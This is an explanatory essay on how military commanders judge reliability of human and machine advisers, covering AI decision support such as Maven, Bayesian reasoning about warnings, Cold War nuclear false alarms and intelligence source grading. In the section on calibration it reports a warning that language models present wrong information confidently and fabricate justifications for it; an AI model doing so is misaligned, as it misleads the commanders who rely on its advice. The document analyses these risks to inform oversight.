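# Judging the reliability of advice in time-critical military command, from people and from machines

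## Who advises a commander, and how long there is to judge the advice

Command and control (C2) is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander learns what is happening and directs forces. Commanders see very little of an operation themselves. A sailor watches a radar screen and reports an aircraft, an analyst compares this week's satellite photograph with last month's, and a program draws a box round a shape in a drone video and labels it a vehicle. The word "adviser" can cover any person or machine whose report, classification or recommendation a commander may act on. Since the mid-2020s, advisers have included large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. Every kind of adviser gives some wrong information, and the commander often has to act before anyone can find out which information is wrong.

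### Inside the room

*Division Officer Training*, an undated and now rather old U.S. Navy course for junior officers, divides the work of a warship's operations room, which the Navy calls the combat information center, into gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and sending on information. The course lists fourteen sources of information, including radar, sonar, lookouts, intelligence reports and weather forecasts. A radar operator detects and tracks surface contacts and proposes a designation for each, which a watch officer or the senior enlisted supervisor must approve before it goes any further. An electronic warfare supervisor does similar work with radar and radio emissions, and makes sure the tactical action officer is told at once about any threatening emitter.

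All this reaches the tactical action officer (TAO), who does the main weighing of the evidence, acts for the captain in the use of weapons and usually holds the authority to release them. The captain has to name every TAO in writing. Two more routine rules in the same course matter just as much for the quality of advice. The watch supervisor assigns people according to ability and rotates them to limit boredom and fatigue, and each radar has its own performance log, which includes breakdowns and repairs. These practices already provide a rough record of how far to trust the sailors and the radars.

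A large headquarters spreads this work over departments. *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (Defense One, 2026) reproduces a description of American targeting by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. (CENTCOM is U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.) He describes six steps, each of which depends on the one before. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. The plans staff turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff turn the plan into orders for the units that fly.

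Software is now used at nearly every step. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It is a decision support system, which sorts information or recommends actions while a person decides. Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in live video, and analysts are responsible for confirming them. A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike, and the user compares them by time, distance and fuel. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also generated courses of action during the 2026 war with Iran.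 These are proposed plans that specify which forces do what, when and how.

More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon official told a conference in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An October licence then opened Maven to every command in the Marine Corps, which had already replaced the manual filing of situation reports with a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Army is delivering its own command software to the corps responsible for the Indo-Pacific, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Military Times, 2026).

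The role of language models inside Maven is less settled. Defense One, again following Joshi, describes Claude as an add-on that helps the other modules work together and makes no targeting recommendations directly. CSIS cites Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, who said that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Both accounts may be true, since developing a course of action is different from recommending a target, but Batir's puts the model much closer to the decision. The model may also be replaced. After the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed in 2026 over limits on Claude's use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Evidence of Claude's reliability in the job would not carry over to its successor.

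According to the CSIS analysis, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024 and matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. This comparison measures efficiency and doesn't show how often either cell got a target wrong. However, the smaller cell has only about a hundredth as many people who could notice such an error.

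### Seconds, minutes and hours

How far a commander can question any of these advisers depends on the time available. The shortest times are in air and missile defence. The destroyer USS Carney spent almost eight months, until May 2024, shooting down weapons fired at ships in the Red Sea by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said the crew had "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" to deal with a ballistic missile, as Nieberg (2024) reported in *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*. In that time they had to confirm that the missile was inbound and within reach of their weapons, and check that nobody was out on deck. Such a missile flies at about 3,000 miles an hour, according to Vice Admiral Brad Cooper in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, the transcript of a television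 interview, so it covers nearly 17 miles in 20 seconds.

A warning of nuclear attack leaves only minutes to judge advice. When satellites and radars show what looks like a missile heading for the United States, a team in Colorado has three minutes to judge whether it is real, according to a radio report carried by Ideastream Public Media (2017). The president then joins an emergency call with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officer) and other commanders, who give their assessment and explain the options. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, reports that a missile from Russia would arrive in around 30 minutes and one from a submarine close to the coast perhaps in half that time. After allowing for detection, assessment and the launch process, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than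 ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Nobody on the call can veto the president's decision. The president can choose from a book of prepared plans or, if there is time, ask U.S. Strategic Command for another.

Those ten minutes are partly a choice, because they apply only if the president wants to launch before the incoming warheads strike. Some analysts would give up that option, because the United States received false warnings of attack several times during the Cold War and a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Others reply that a president is already free to wait, that having both options strengthens deterrence, and that a president and advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. The last point may well be right, but it depends heavily on the judgement of someone who may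 never have heard these advisers in a real emergency.

Conventional strikes on fleeting targets, which may move or hide at any moment, now run on a similar timescale. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Maven's users can do in minutes what used to take hundreds of people hours or even days. By the CSIS account, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That is not how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and staffs pick some targets before a war begins. Still, no single commander could have examined each target in detail.

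People have traditionally had hours for planning. U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, used to spend "four to five people hours" on a summary of the past day for its commander, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). A tool inside Maven now produces it in about 15 seconds. The slower method left the commander with staff officers who had read the material and could say where a number came from.

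### A fact, a label, a plan

Advice can be a report of fact, a classification or a recommended action, and each can be wrong for different reasons. A report of fact, such as "aircraft, bearing 040, descending", may be false because a sensor is faulty, the enemy has put out decoys or the object has since moved. Malcolm Cook, a human-factors researcher writing in RUSI's *Human factors in complex decision-making* after a 2003 conference, observed that battlefield data can become invalid "in minutes or months". People also distort facts deliberately. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, writes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that American units in Vietnam exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors when the Pentagon was using the body count to measure progress.

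A classification interprets a fact, and it can be wrong even when the fact is right. Ships challenge unknown aircraft with a system called identification friend or foe, and friendly military aircraft carry a transponder that replies with a code. According to the air warfare lesson of the same U.S. Navy course, an aircraft that doesn't reply may be neutral, hostile, or friendly with a broken transponder. "No reply" is a true report in all three cases. An operator who reports "hostile" instead has added an inference, perhaps based on the aircraft's course or on what the operator expected to see.

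A recommended action can be bad even when fact and label are both correct, because its quality also depends on what the enemy will do next and what the commander is trying to achieve. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which there are no accurate models and little directly observed data. Ranking aircraft by fuel and distance relies mostly on physical laws, but recommending a course of action also requires predicting human behaviour. Gallitelli worries that staffs using COA-GPT, an experimental planning system that drafts several courses of action at once, will rely too heavily on numbers that leave out morale, friction and luck.

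An outdated record can easily lead to a strike on the wrong target. Early in the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. According to Defense One's summary of press reports, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once been part of the military base next door and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the staff planned the strike using a label that was roughly a decade out of date. Defense One concludes that the speed of targeting had overwhelmed the ability to verify. That is plausible, since staff in a hurry are less likely to compare an entry with recent imagery, but a slower staff that skipped this check would also have hit the school.

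### What "reliable" consists of

Reliability has several parts, which a weather app can illustrate. Suppose that 20 of 100 days are wet, and that the app forecasts rain on 18 of the wet days and 8 of the dry ones. The base rate of rain, meaning how often it occurs at all, before anyone hears a forecast, is 20 percent. The app's hit rate, the share of real threats (here, rain) that an adviser reports as threats, is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that an adviser reports as threats, is 8 out of 80, or 10 percent. How far to trust a forecast of rain depends on all three rates. In a desert, where rain is rare, most of the same app's forecasts of rain would be false alarms.

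The two rates also show which way an adviser errs. An app that forecast rain every day would have a perfect hit rate but be useless. Someone who hates getting wet might still want an app that leans toward forecasting rain. Similarly, a captain who would rather waste a missile than lose the ship might want an adviser biased toward calling contacts hostile, but that bias could lead the captain to shoot down an airliner.

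If the app gives percentages, it can also be judged on its calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. About 80 percent of the days it marks at 80 percent should be wet. An app can be good at telling wet days from dry ones and still be badly calibrated, for instance by showing 99 percent when 80 would be accurate. CSET warns that language models can mislead in this way, presenting incorrect information confidently and fabricating justifications for it. A self-assured staff officer can mislead a commander in much the same way.

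A good record may not hold in new conditions. An app tuned on the coast may be less accurate when its owner moves to the mountains, however excellent its record. CSET lists this among the chief weaknesses of AI in command, because such systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and data about actual war is scarce.

The last two terms describe the person using the app. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice despite other evidence against it, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Someone shows it by leaving the umbrella at home under a black sky because the app shows sun. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice although it is correct or known to be better than the alternative. Someone shows it by ignoring the app after getting soaked at one picnic and relying on an uncle's guess instead.

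### Trust settled in advance

The less time a commander has, the more of this judging must happen beforehand. Nobody can check an operator's false-alarm rate in nine seconds. Robertson said that the Carney needed "100% confidence" in its TAOs, its watch teams and the systems that detect missiles. No adviser is 100% reliable, so his confidence was closer to a decision to stop questioning them, which he had to make before the launch, based on training, qualification and known equipment. Experience added to that confidence. The ship engaged Houthi weapons 51 times, and Robertson said that most of the crew's anxiety came after the first engagement, before they had learned any pattern in the attacks.

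A commander with minutes to judge advice can ask some questions, and it helps to know which ones could have been answered in advance. Three US Navy officers, Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025), imagine a carrier group that may have only minutes to respond to an attack, and list questions its watch would ask. One is how far away the enemy's airborne radar can detect the ships, compared with the range of a destroyer's own warning receiver. Staff can work that out the week before. Another is whether the loss of the satellite link is a breakdown, interference or jamming. That question arises only on the day, so it is an ad hoc query, an unplanned question from a commander to a subordinate, staff section or system during an operation. Finding the answer uses up some of the minutes available.

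CSET's advice for machine advisers, like the Navy's written designation of a TAO, relies on judgement made beforehand. CSET recommends that commanders set in advance the time, place and context in which a unit may use a decision support system, that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations, and that units be recertified at regular intervals. The weakness of judging beforehand, for both people and software, is that the judgement becomes less reliable the more combat conditions differ from test conditions.

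Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that before tools like Maven, analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If a machine does the collecting, analysts could use the time they save to test what it tells them, and CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. The first day in Iran suggests that much of the time saved went into handling more targets, since by the CSIS account there were ten times as many as had been possible before Maven. Admiral Cooper, by then head of Central Command, said that AI lets his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Defense One describes the military benefit as moving faster than the enemy can react, but a staff that uses the time this way can't also use it to check the advice.

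## How much certainty is enough to act: base rates, error rates and the price of waiting

When a warning arrives, a commander who knows an adviser's hit rate and false-alarm rate still has to work out how likely the threat is to be real, and how likely it must be before acting is better than waiting. Nuclear early warning is a good example for both calculations because a mistake in either direction could be catastrophic and investigators have reconstructed some of the false alarms almost minute by minute.

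### From a warning to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 20 percent becomes odds of 1 to 4. In that form the rule is:

odds after a report = odds before it × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is when the threat is real than when it isn't.

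Suppose a sensor that watches for missile attack has a hit rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and that the base rate of attack is 1 in 10,000 occasions on which it could raise an alarm. In a million such occasions, the sensor would report 99 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 harmless cases. Only 99 of its 10,098 warnings, just under 1 percent, would be real, even though the sensor is right 99 percent of the time, because attacks are so much rarer than its mistakes. Calculating with odds gives the same answer. The odds of attack are 1 to 9,999 before any warning, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 99 (the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate) gives odds of 1 to 101 after one warning.

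A warning from a second sensor with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 99 again. They become 9,801 to 9,999, a probability of about 50 percent. A third warning brings them to about 97 to 1, or 99 percent. This multiplication works only if the sensors are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. If both reports come from the same faulty computer, the second adds nothing.

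A sensor's silence is also evidence. If a sensor with these error rates should have detected any attack by now and has reported nothing, the likelihood ratio is 1 percent divided by 99 percent, or 1/99. One warning and one silence cancel exactly, returning the probability to 1 in 10,000.

The base rate of attack matters as much as the accuracy of the sensors. The table repeats the calculation for a crisis in which an attack has become a hundred times more likely.

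| Independent warnings | Calm (base rate 1 in 10,000) | Crisis (base rate 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1% |
| One | 1% | 50% |
| Two | 50% | 99% |
| Three | 99% | 99.99% |

The columns could also stand for two officers who look at the same screen with different prior opinions about the enemy. Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist who headed the Center for Defense Information, built a 2004 article on this point. Outside the Beltway's *The Logic of Intelligence Failure* quotes his view that prior opinion plays a critical role in avoiding accidental nuclear war, and that all one can reasonably ask is that people revise it properly as intelligence arrives. A blogger's 2009 summary of the same article, also titled *The Logic of Intelligence Failure*, adds that repeated updating narrows the gap between belief and reality. In the table, the two officers are far apart after one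 warning and almost agree after three, but a warning crew may not have time to wait for three.

The method's weak point is its inputs. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, an analysis of American warning systems, cautions that the probabilities may be fuzzy because there is so little evidence from which to estimate them. Nobody has a measured base rate for a missile attack on a superpower, and the 1 in 10,000 here is only an illustration. The rate also changes as US-Russian tension rises and falls, which RAND treats as a factor in every route to accidental launch that it examines. Rough figures are still enough to show a crew that one alarm on a quiet night is probably false, even if the equipment is excellent.

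### The point at which acting is better

Let p be the probability that the threat is real. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning action against a threat that doesn't exist, and let M be the cost of a miss, meaning failure to act against one that does. Correct choices cost nothing. Acting then costs (1 − p) × F on average, and holding off costs p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

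act when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M)

The probability threshold for acting depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent.

For a warship under missile attack, a false alarm might waste one interceptor, while a miss might lose the ship. If losing the ship is a thousand times as bad as wasting an interceptor, the captain should fire at anything with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being a missile. If the contact might instead be an airliner, and the captain thinks shooting one down would be as bad as losing the ship, the threshold rises to 50 percent, about 500 times as high, even with the same radar.

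With a nuclear launch, F is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. M is smaller than it first appears, because launching doesn't stop the incoming warheads. A president who waits loses the missiles destroyed on the ground, and perhaps the ability to order any retaliation. If F is a thousand times M, the threshold is 99.9 percent, and even three independent warnings on a calm day fall short of it. If waiting would leave the president unable to retaliate, and that would be as bad as a mistaken war, the threshold is 50 percent and two warnings are enough. Much of the argument over launching on warning is about the size of M. Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of American strategic forces, who said that planners had built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". In these terms, Butler's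 complaint was that the planners' own war plans had made M large.

Few decisions in a warning centre are about whether to launch. Starting a bomber's engines, for example, uses some fuel and might alarm the other side. A 1 percent probability of attack can easily justify it.

Waiting for another report can do damage by delaying the response. Suppose two warnings have brought p to 50 percent, and F and M are both 100. The average loss is then 50 whether the commander acts at once or never acts. If the commander instead waits for a third report, as good as the others, and follows it, there is a half percent chance of missing a real attack and a half percent chance of acting on a false alarm, which together add up to an average loss of 1. In the 49.5 percent of cases where the attack is real and the third report detects it, the delay also does some damage, D. Waiting is better as long as 1 +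 0.495 × D is below 50, or D is below about 99. So the commander should wait unless a late response is practically as bad as none. It often would be for the captain of the Carney, who had nine to 20 seconds. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which applies a Bayesian model to Pearl Harbor, includes the lead time that a response needs in the decision about when to warn.

### Confirming with two kinds of sensor

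American early warning gets independent reports from sensors that work on different physical principles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of two senators who investigated that year's incidents, describes how satellites detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor and ground radars then track the missile in flight. The military calls this "dual phenomenology". A natural event that fools one kind of sensor is unlikely to fool the other. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and produced a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The moon has no rocket motor for an infrared sensor to detect, but a second radar of the same design might have produced the same false report.

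Missile-warning satellites have to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they often react to other things. When that happened, duty officers at four command posts would evaluate the detection in a conference call. In the 18 months to June 1980 they held 147 such calls about detections that might have threatened North America, roughly one every four days. Four led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to a missile attack conference, which includes the president. All 147 were false alarms, so the record contains no evidence about the hit rate, the share of real attacks the system would detect.

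Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack leaves less time to decide, because radar detects a missile minutes after a satellite does. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) compares launching on evidence from one family of sensors with launching only when satellites and radars agree. Its *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) estimates how long an American president would have to decide, drawing largely on earlier work by Wallace and colleagues. Against land-based missiles, the most likely figure is about 20 minutes if one family is enough and 15 if both must agree. Against submarine missiles, it is about three minutes with one family and effectively no time with both. Requiring both is therefore workable against land-based missiles but nearly impossible against submarine missiles.

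Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require warnings from two types of sensor in calm times and accept one in a crisis. They quote Blair's 1993 book on how NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, assessed possible attacks. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Blair worried that a crisis plus one false alarm would then convince NORAD that an attack was under way. A crisis should raise the estimated odds of attack, because the base rate is higher. But NORAD gave it the same weight as a sensor, and on the figures in the table, a crisis and one warning leave only an even chance of attack, which doesn't justify high confidence. In a crisis, NORAD would also have counted an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, for fear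 of sabotage. Since sensors fail for many ordinary reasons, a failure must have a far lower likelihood ratio than a detection.

### Training data and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and in the Pentagon's command centre. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how staff contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. According to another of the organisation's accounts, about six minutes passed before satellite data also failed to confirm an attack and leaders decided against retaliation. Tension was low at the time, and some staff had doubts from the beginning.

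Early press stories blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated a Soviet attack for a computer test had somehow got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Because such a simulation is designed to look like a real attack, studying the screen more closely would not have helped, and the crews had to check the sensors. With the error rates used above, one warning and two sensor checks that found nothing leave a probability of about one in a million that the attack was real.

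The alarms of the following summer looked much less like an attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs them from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later, 200. By Hart and Goldwater's account, SAC staff telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. Within about two minutes the SAC duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles at 2:31. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 submarine missiles. A later reading showed 220 land-based missiles that had "already impacted".

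Air Force staff told the senators' investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The staff gave three reasons. The satellites and radars, which fed the command posts directly as well as through NORAD, had detected nothing. The numbers didn't follow the sequence of a real attack. And different command posts were being shown different attacks. The last two are also Bayesian evidence, since a real attack would almost never produce such a jumble but a broken machine easily could.

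The fault was in a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines to the other posts by continuously sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly turned some of the zeros into 2s. No sensor had produced a false reading, so the relevant false-alarm rate was that of the whole path from sensor to screen. NORAD staff thought computers and communications equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but they kept no records of it before June 1980. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

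NORAD decided the alarm was false well before the alert ended. It declared everything clear at 2:28 and judged the data false at 2:40. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference at 2:49, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as a routine consequence. The conference ended at 2:57 and SAC's alert ended a minute later, 33 minutes after the first reading. Hart and Goldwater accept the explanation that the officer wanted to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous and thinks people were following a checklist that had no entry for a display they didn't trust.

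Three days later NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce the error when the false missiles reappeared. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD formally reported no threat after three and a half minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. Hart and Goldwater call the engine starts prudent because bombers have very few minutes to escape. The threshold formula supports that view for 3 June, but its support is much less clear for 6 June, when SAC knew that the display had just failed. If a faulty display is as likely as not to show missiles when there are none, its likelihood ratio drops from 99 to about 2, and a warning from it leaves the probability of an attack at 0.02 percent. The alerts also carried risk. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with their own, a defence official would not rule it out. SAC afterwards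 told its duty officer to compare the sensors' own data with NORAD's, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounts in his memoirs that on one of these nights President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He chose to wait for confirmation, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before he meant to ring Carter, a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, whereas Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 would fit the chip that produced 2s, though 250 wouldn't. Whatever the date, Brzezinski was right to use part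 of the president's time to get a second report.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because launch was still several decisions away, but crews had started engines and an aircraft had taken off for no reason. The senators also raised a concern that is harder to dismiss, which was whether crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. An enemy able to cause false alarms could raise their rate on purpose, and every later warning would then deserve less belief.

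### Colonel Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet satellite control centre south of Moscow reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Relations were tense, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks before. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no malfunction. Operators watching the satellite's picture could see no launch. Less than five minutes after the alarm began, Petrov told the higher command centre that it was false, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

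*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight reflected off high clouds above a Montana missile base at exactly the angle needed to reach the Soviet satellite. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult light. The year after the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began watching the American missile fields from a second angle.

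Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false. A surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year (a low base rate), an American attack would not consist of a few missiles, and the satellite system was new and known for false alarms (a high false-alarm rate). Suppose that a real American attack would have shown up as five missiles only one time in a hundred, and that the system was as likely to report five missiles by mistake. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the alarm is not evidence either way. But this argument depends on knowing how the enemy would attack. Blair writes that both superpowers were vulnerable to a small strike on their leaders, so a report of only five missiles was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds.

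Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people have Petrov in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. There is good reason to see him that way. The computer's classification of the signal took no account of how wars start or how new the system was. Petrov considered both, even though the equipment checks found no fault and the computer kept giving the same answer. Podvig draws the same lesson from the wider Soviet record, in which operators judged both the context of an alarm and how far to trust the system that raised it.

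Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. In Keating's telling, he chose not to alert his superiors, but Podvig finds that the alarm had probably gone up the whole chain automatically before Petrov gave his assessment. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, argues that analysing the alarm was the job of a higher centre, which compared it with other sensors. It also notes that Petrov's interviews differ on whether he used the operators' observations.

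Podvig thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Soviet leaders could have responded to the warning with a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, but they would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving one. Waiting for explosions would have almost eliminated the risk of acting on a false alarm. The Soviet military could wait because it planned to absorb a first strike. Under the assumptions in one document, only 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Blair disagrees and writes that the Soviet Union copied the American policy of launching on warning. Podvig's account is more detailed and uses the testimony of Soviet insiders, although he concedes that the surviving record is fragmentary.

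Even if the outcome had depended entirely on Petrov, one correct call is little evidence of how often such calls are correct. Barrett and colleagues had the same problem estimating how likely leaders are to launch on a convincing false alarm in calm times. Their only case was a Norwegian research rocket that set off a Russian alarm in 1995 and led to no launch. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, one case without a launch lowers the average estimate only to one in three. By the same calculation, an officer with Petrov's record has a one in three chance of getting the next false alarm wrong. He may well have been far more reliable than that, but one incident can't show it.

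In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and Podvig reports that all but one recognised the mistake. People also caused some of the alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site ran training data without telling headquarters while showing a visiting party official how the system worked. A Chinese missile attack appeared on screens as far up as the General Staff, and a higher command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

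The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the Hudson Institute quotes, calls this problem "the catch 22 of close calls". False alarms that people caught may show that the safeguards work, or that people have been lucky so far. Sagan also argues that the American alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. All of these cases also involved only harmless events. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have matched Petrov's record, but would also have dismissed a real attack. Measuring both error rates requires exercises that mix simulated attacks with false alarms, run on crews who don't know which they are facing.

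## Grading human sources and staff before a crisis

Very few informants or watch officers have a measured hit rate or false-alarm rate, so armed forces judge people in advance by less precise methods. Intelligence staffs grade each source and each report on a shared scale. Analysts attach words such as "likely" to their forecasts, and navies certify watch teams before their ships sail. Commanders also draw on their own experience of working with these people.

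### A letter for the source, a number for the report

NATO forces grade intelligence with a letter and a number. The British Admiralty devised this system, still called the Admiralty Code, around the start of the Second World War. The letter rates how reliable the source has been. The number rates how likely the report is to be true, given everything else the staff knows. NATO calls this second rating credibility, and older American manuals called it accuracy.

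The percentages in the table come from Samet (1975), *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Samet asked 37 U.S. Army captains near the end of an intelligence course to estimate the probability that a report with each grade would be true.

| Source | Captains' average | Report | Captains' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, completely reliable | 86% | 1, confirmed by other sources | 93% |
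| B, usually reliable | 73% | 2, probably true | 79% |
| C, fairly reliable | 57% | 3, possibly true | 61% |
| D, not usually reliable | 36% | 4, doubtfully true | 38% |
| E, unreliable | 18% | 5, improbable | 21% |
| F, cannot be judged | none | 6, cannot be judged | none |

A grade of F or 6 means that the grader has no basis for judging, as with an informant's first report, rather than that the source or report belongs at the bottom of the scale. The NATO standard, which Dragos reproduces in a paper for a working group on uncertainty, allows a 6 only when the grader can't accurately give a higher grade.

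Suppose a dock worker tells an intelligence officer that three missile boats left harbour at dawn. The officer first checks the dock worker's file. Of his nine earlier reports, seven proved true, one proved false and one was never settled, so the officer rates him B, usually reliable. The officer then judges the report separately from its source by comparing it with other information. A satellite photograph from the day before shows three boats taking on fuel, which fits, but nobody else has seen them leave. The officer rates the report 2, probably true, and sends it forward as B2.

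An hour later a patrol aircraft finds three fast boats heading out to sea. The officer changes the number to 1 because a separate source has confirmed the report. The letter stays at B, though the dock worker's file now has eight true reports. If a drone had instead filmed all three boats at the pier after dawn, the officer would have made the report a B5, an improbable item from a good source. On average, Samet's captains gave a B2 report an 81 percent chance of being true, a B1 92 percent and a B5 31 percent.

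NATO requires the grader to judge the letter for the source and the number for the report independently, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose the boats were as likely to have left as not, and the dock worker is four times as likely to report a departure when there has been one as when there hasn't. His report raises the odds of a departure to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If the grader gives the report a good number merely because he is a good source, the reader may count one man's word twice and put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94 percent.

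The Army manual that the captains used treated the letter as an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true. That is neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. It leaves out everything the source failed to report, and it depends on the base rate. The weather app described earlier was right in 18 of its 26 forecasts of rain, or 69 percent, which is close to what the captains meant by a B. In a place where only 2 days in 100 are wet, the same app with the same error rates would be right in about 16 percent of its forecasts of rain, and would deserve an E. Similarly, an informant who earned a B in a busy port could get a much lower grade in a quiet one while being just as observant.

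### What officers do with the grades

In practice, officers don't keep the two ratings separate. Samet cites an Army field exercise from the 1960s in which fewer than half of the reports carried ratings. Of the ratings given, 87 percent paired a letter with the matching number, A with 1, B with 2 and so on. B2 alone made up 74 percent. Some matching is natural, since good sources tend to send true reports, but a commander who hears "B2" three times out of four doesn't learn much from it.

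Different officers also do not reliably give the same report the same grade. In a follow-on study that Samet also cites, officers on an intelligence course graded reports for which the school had set answers. They differed from the school about 15 percent of the time on the letter and 49 percent of the time on the number. They probably differed more on the number partly because it requires weighing the report against everything else that has come in, while the letter mostly requires checking the source's file. The researchers also tried a flow diagram of simple questions to lead officers to the right grade, but it made no difference.

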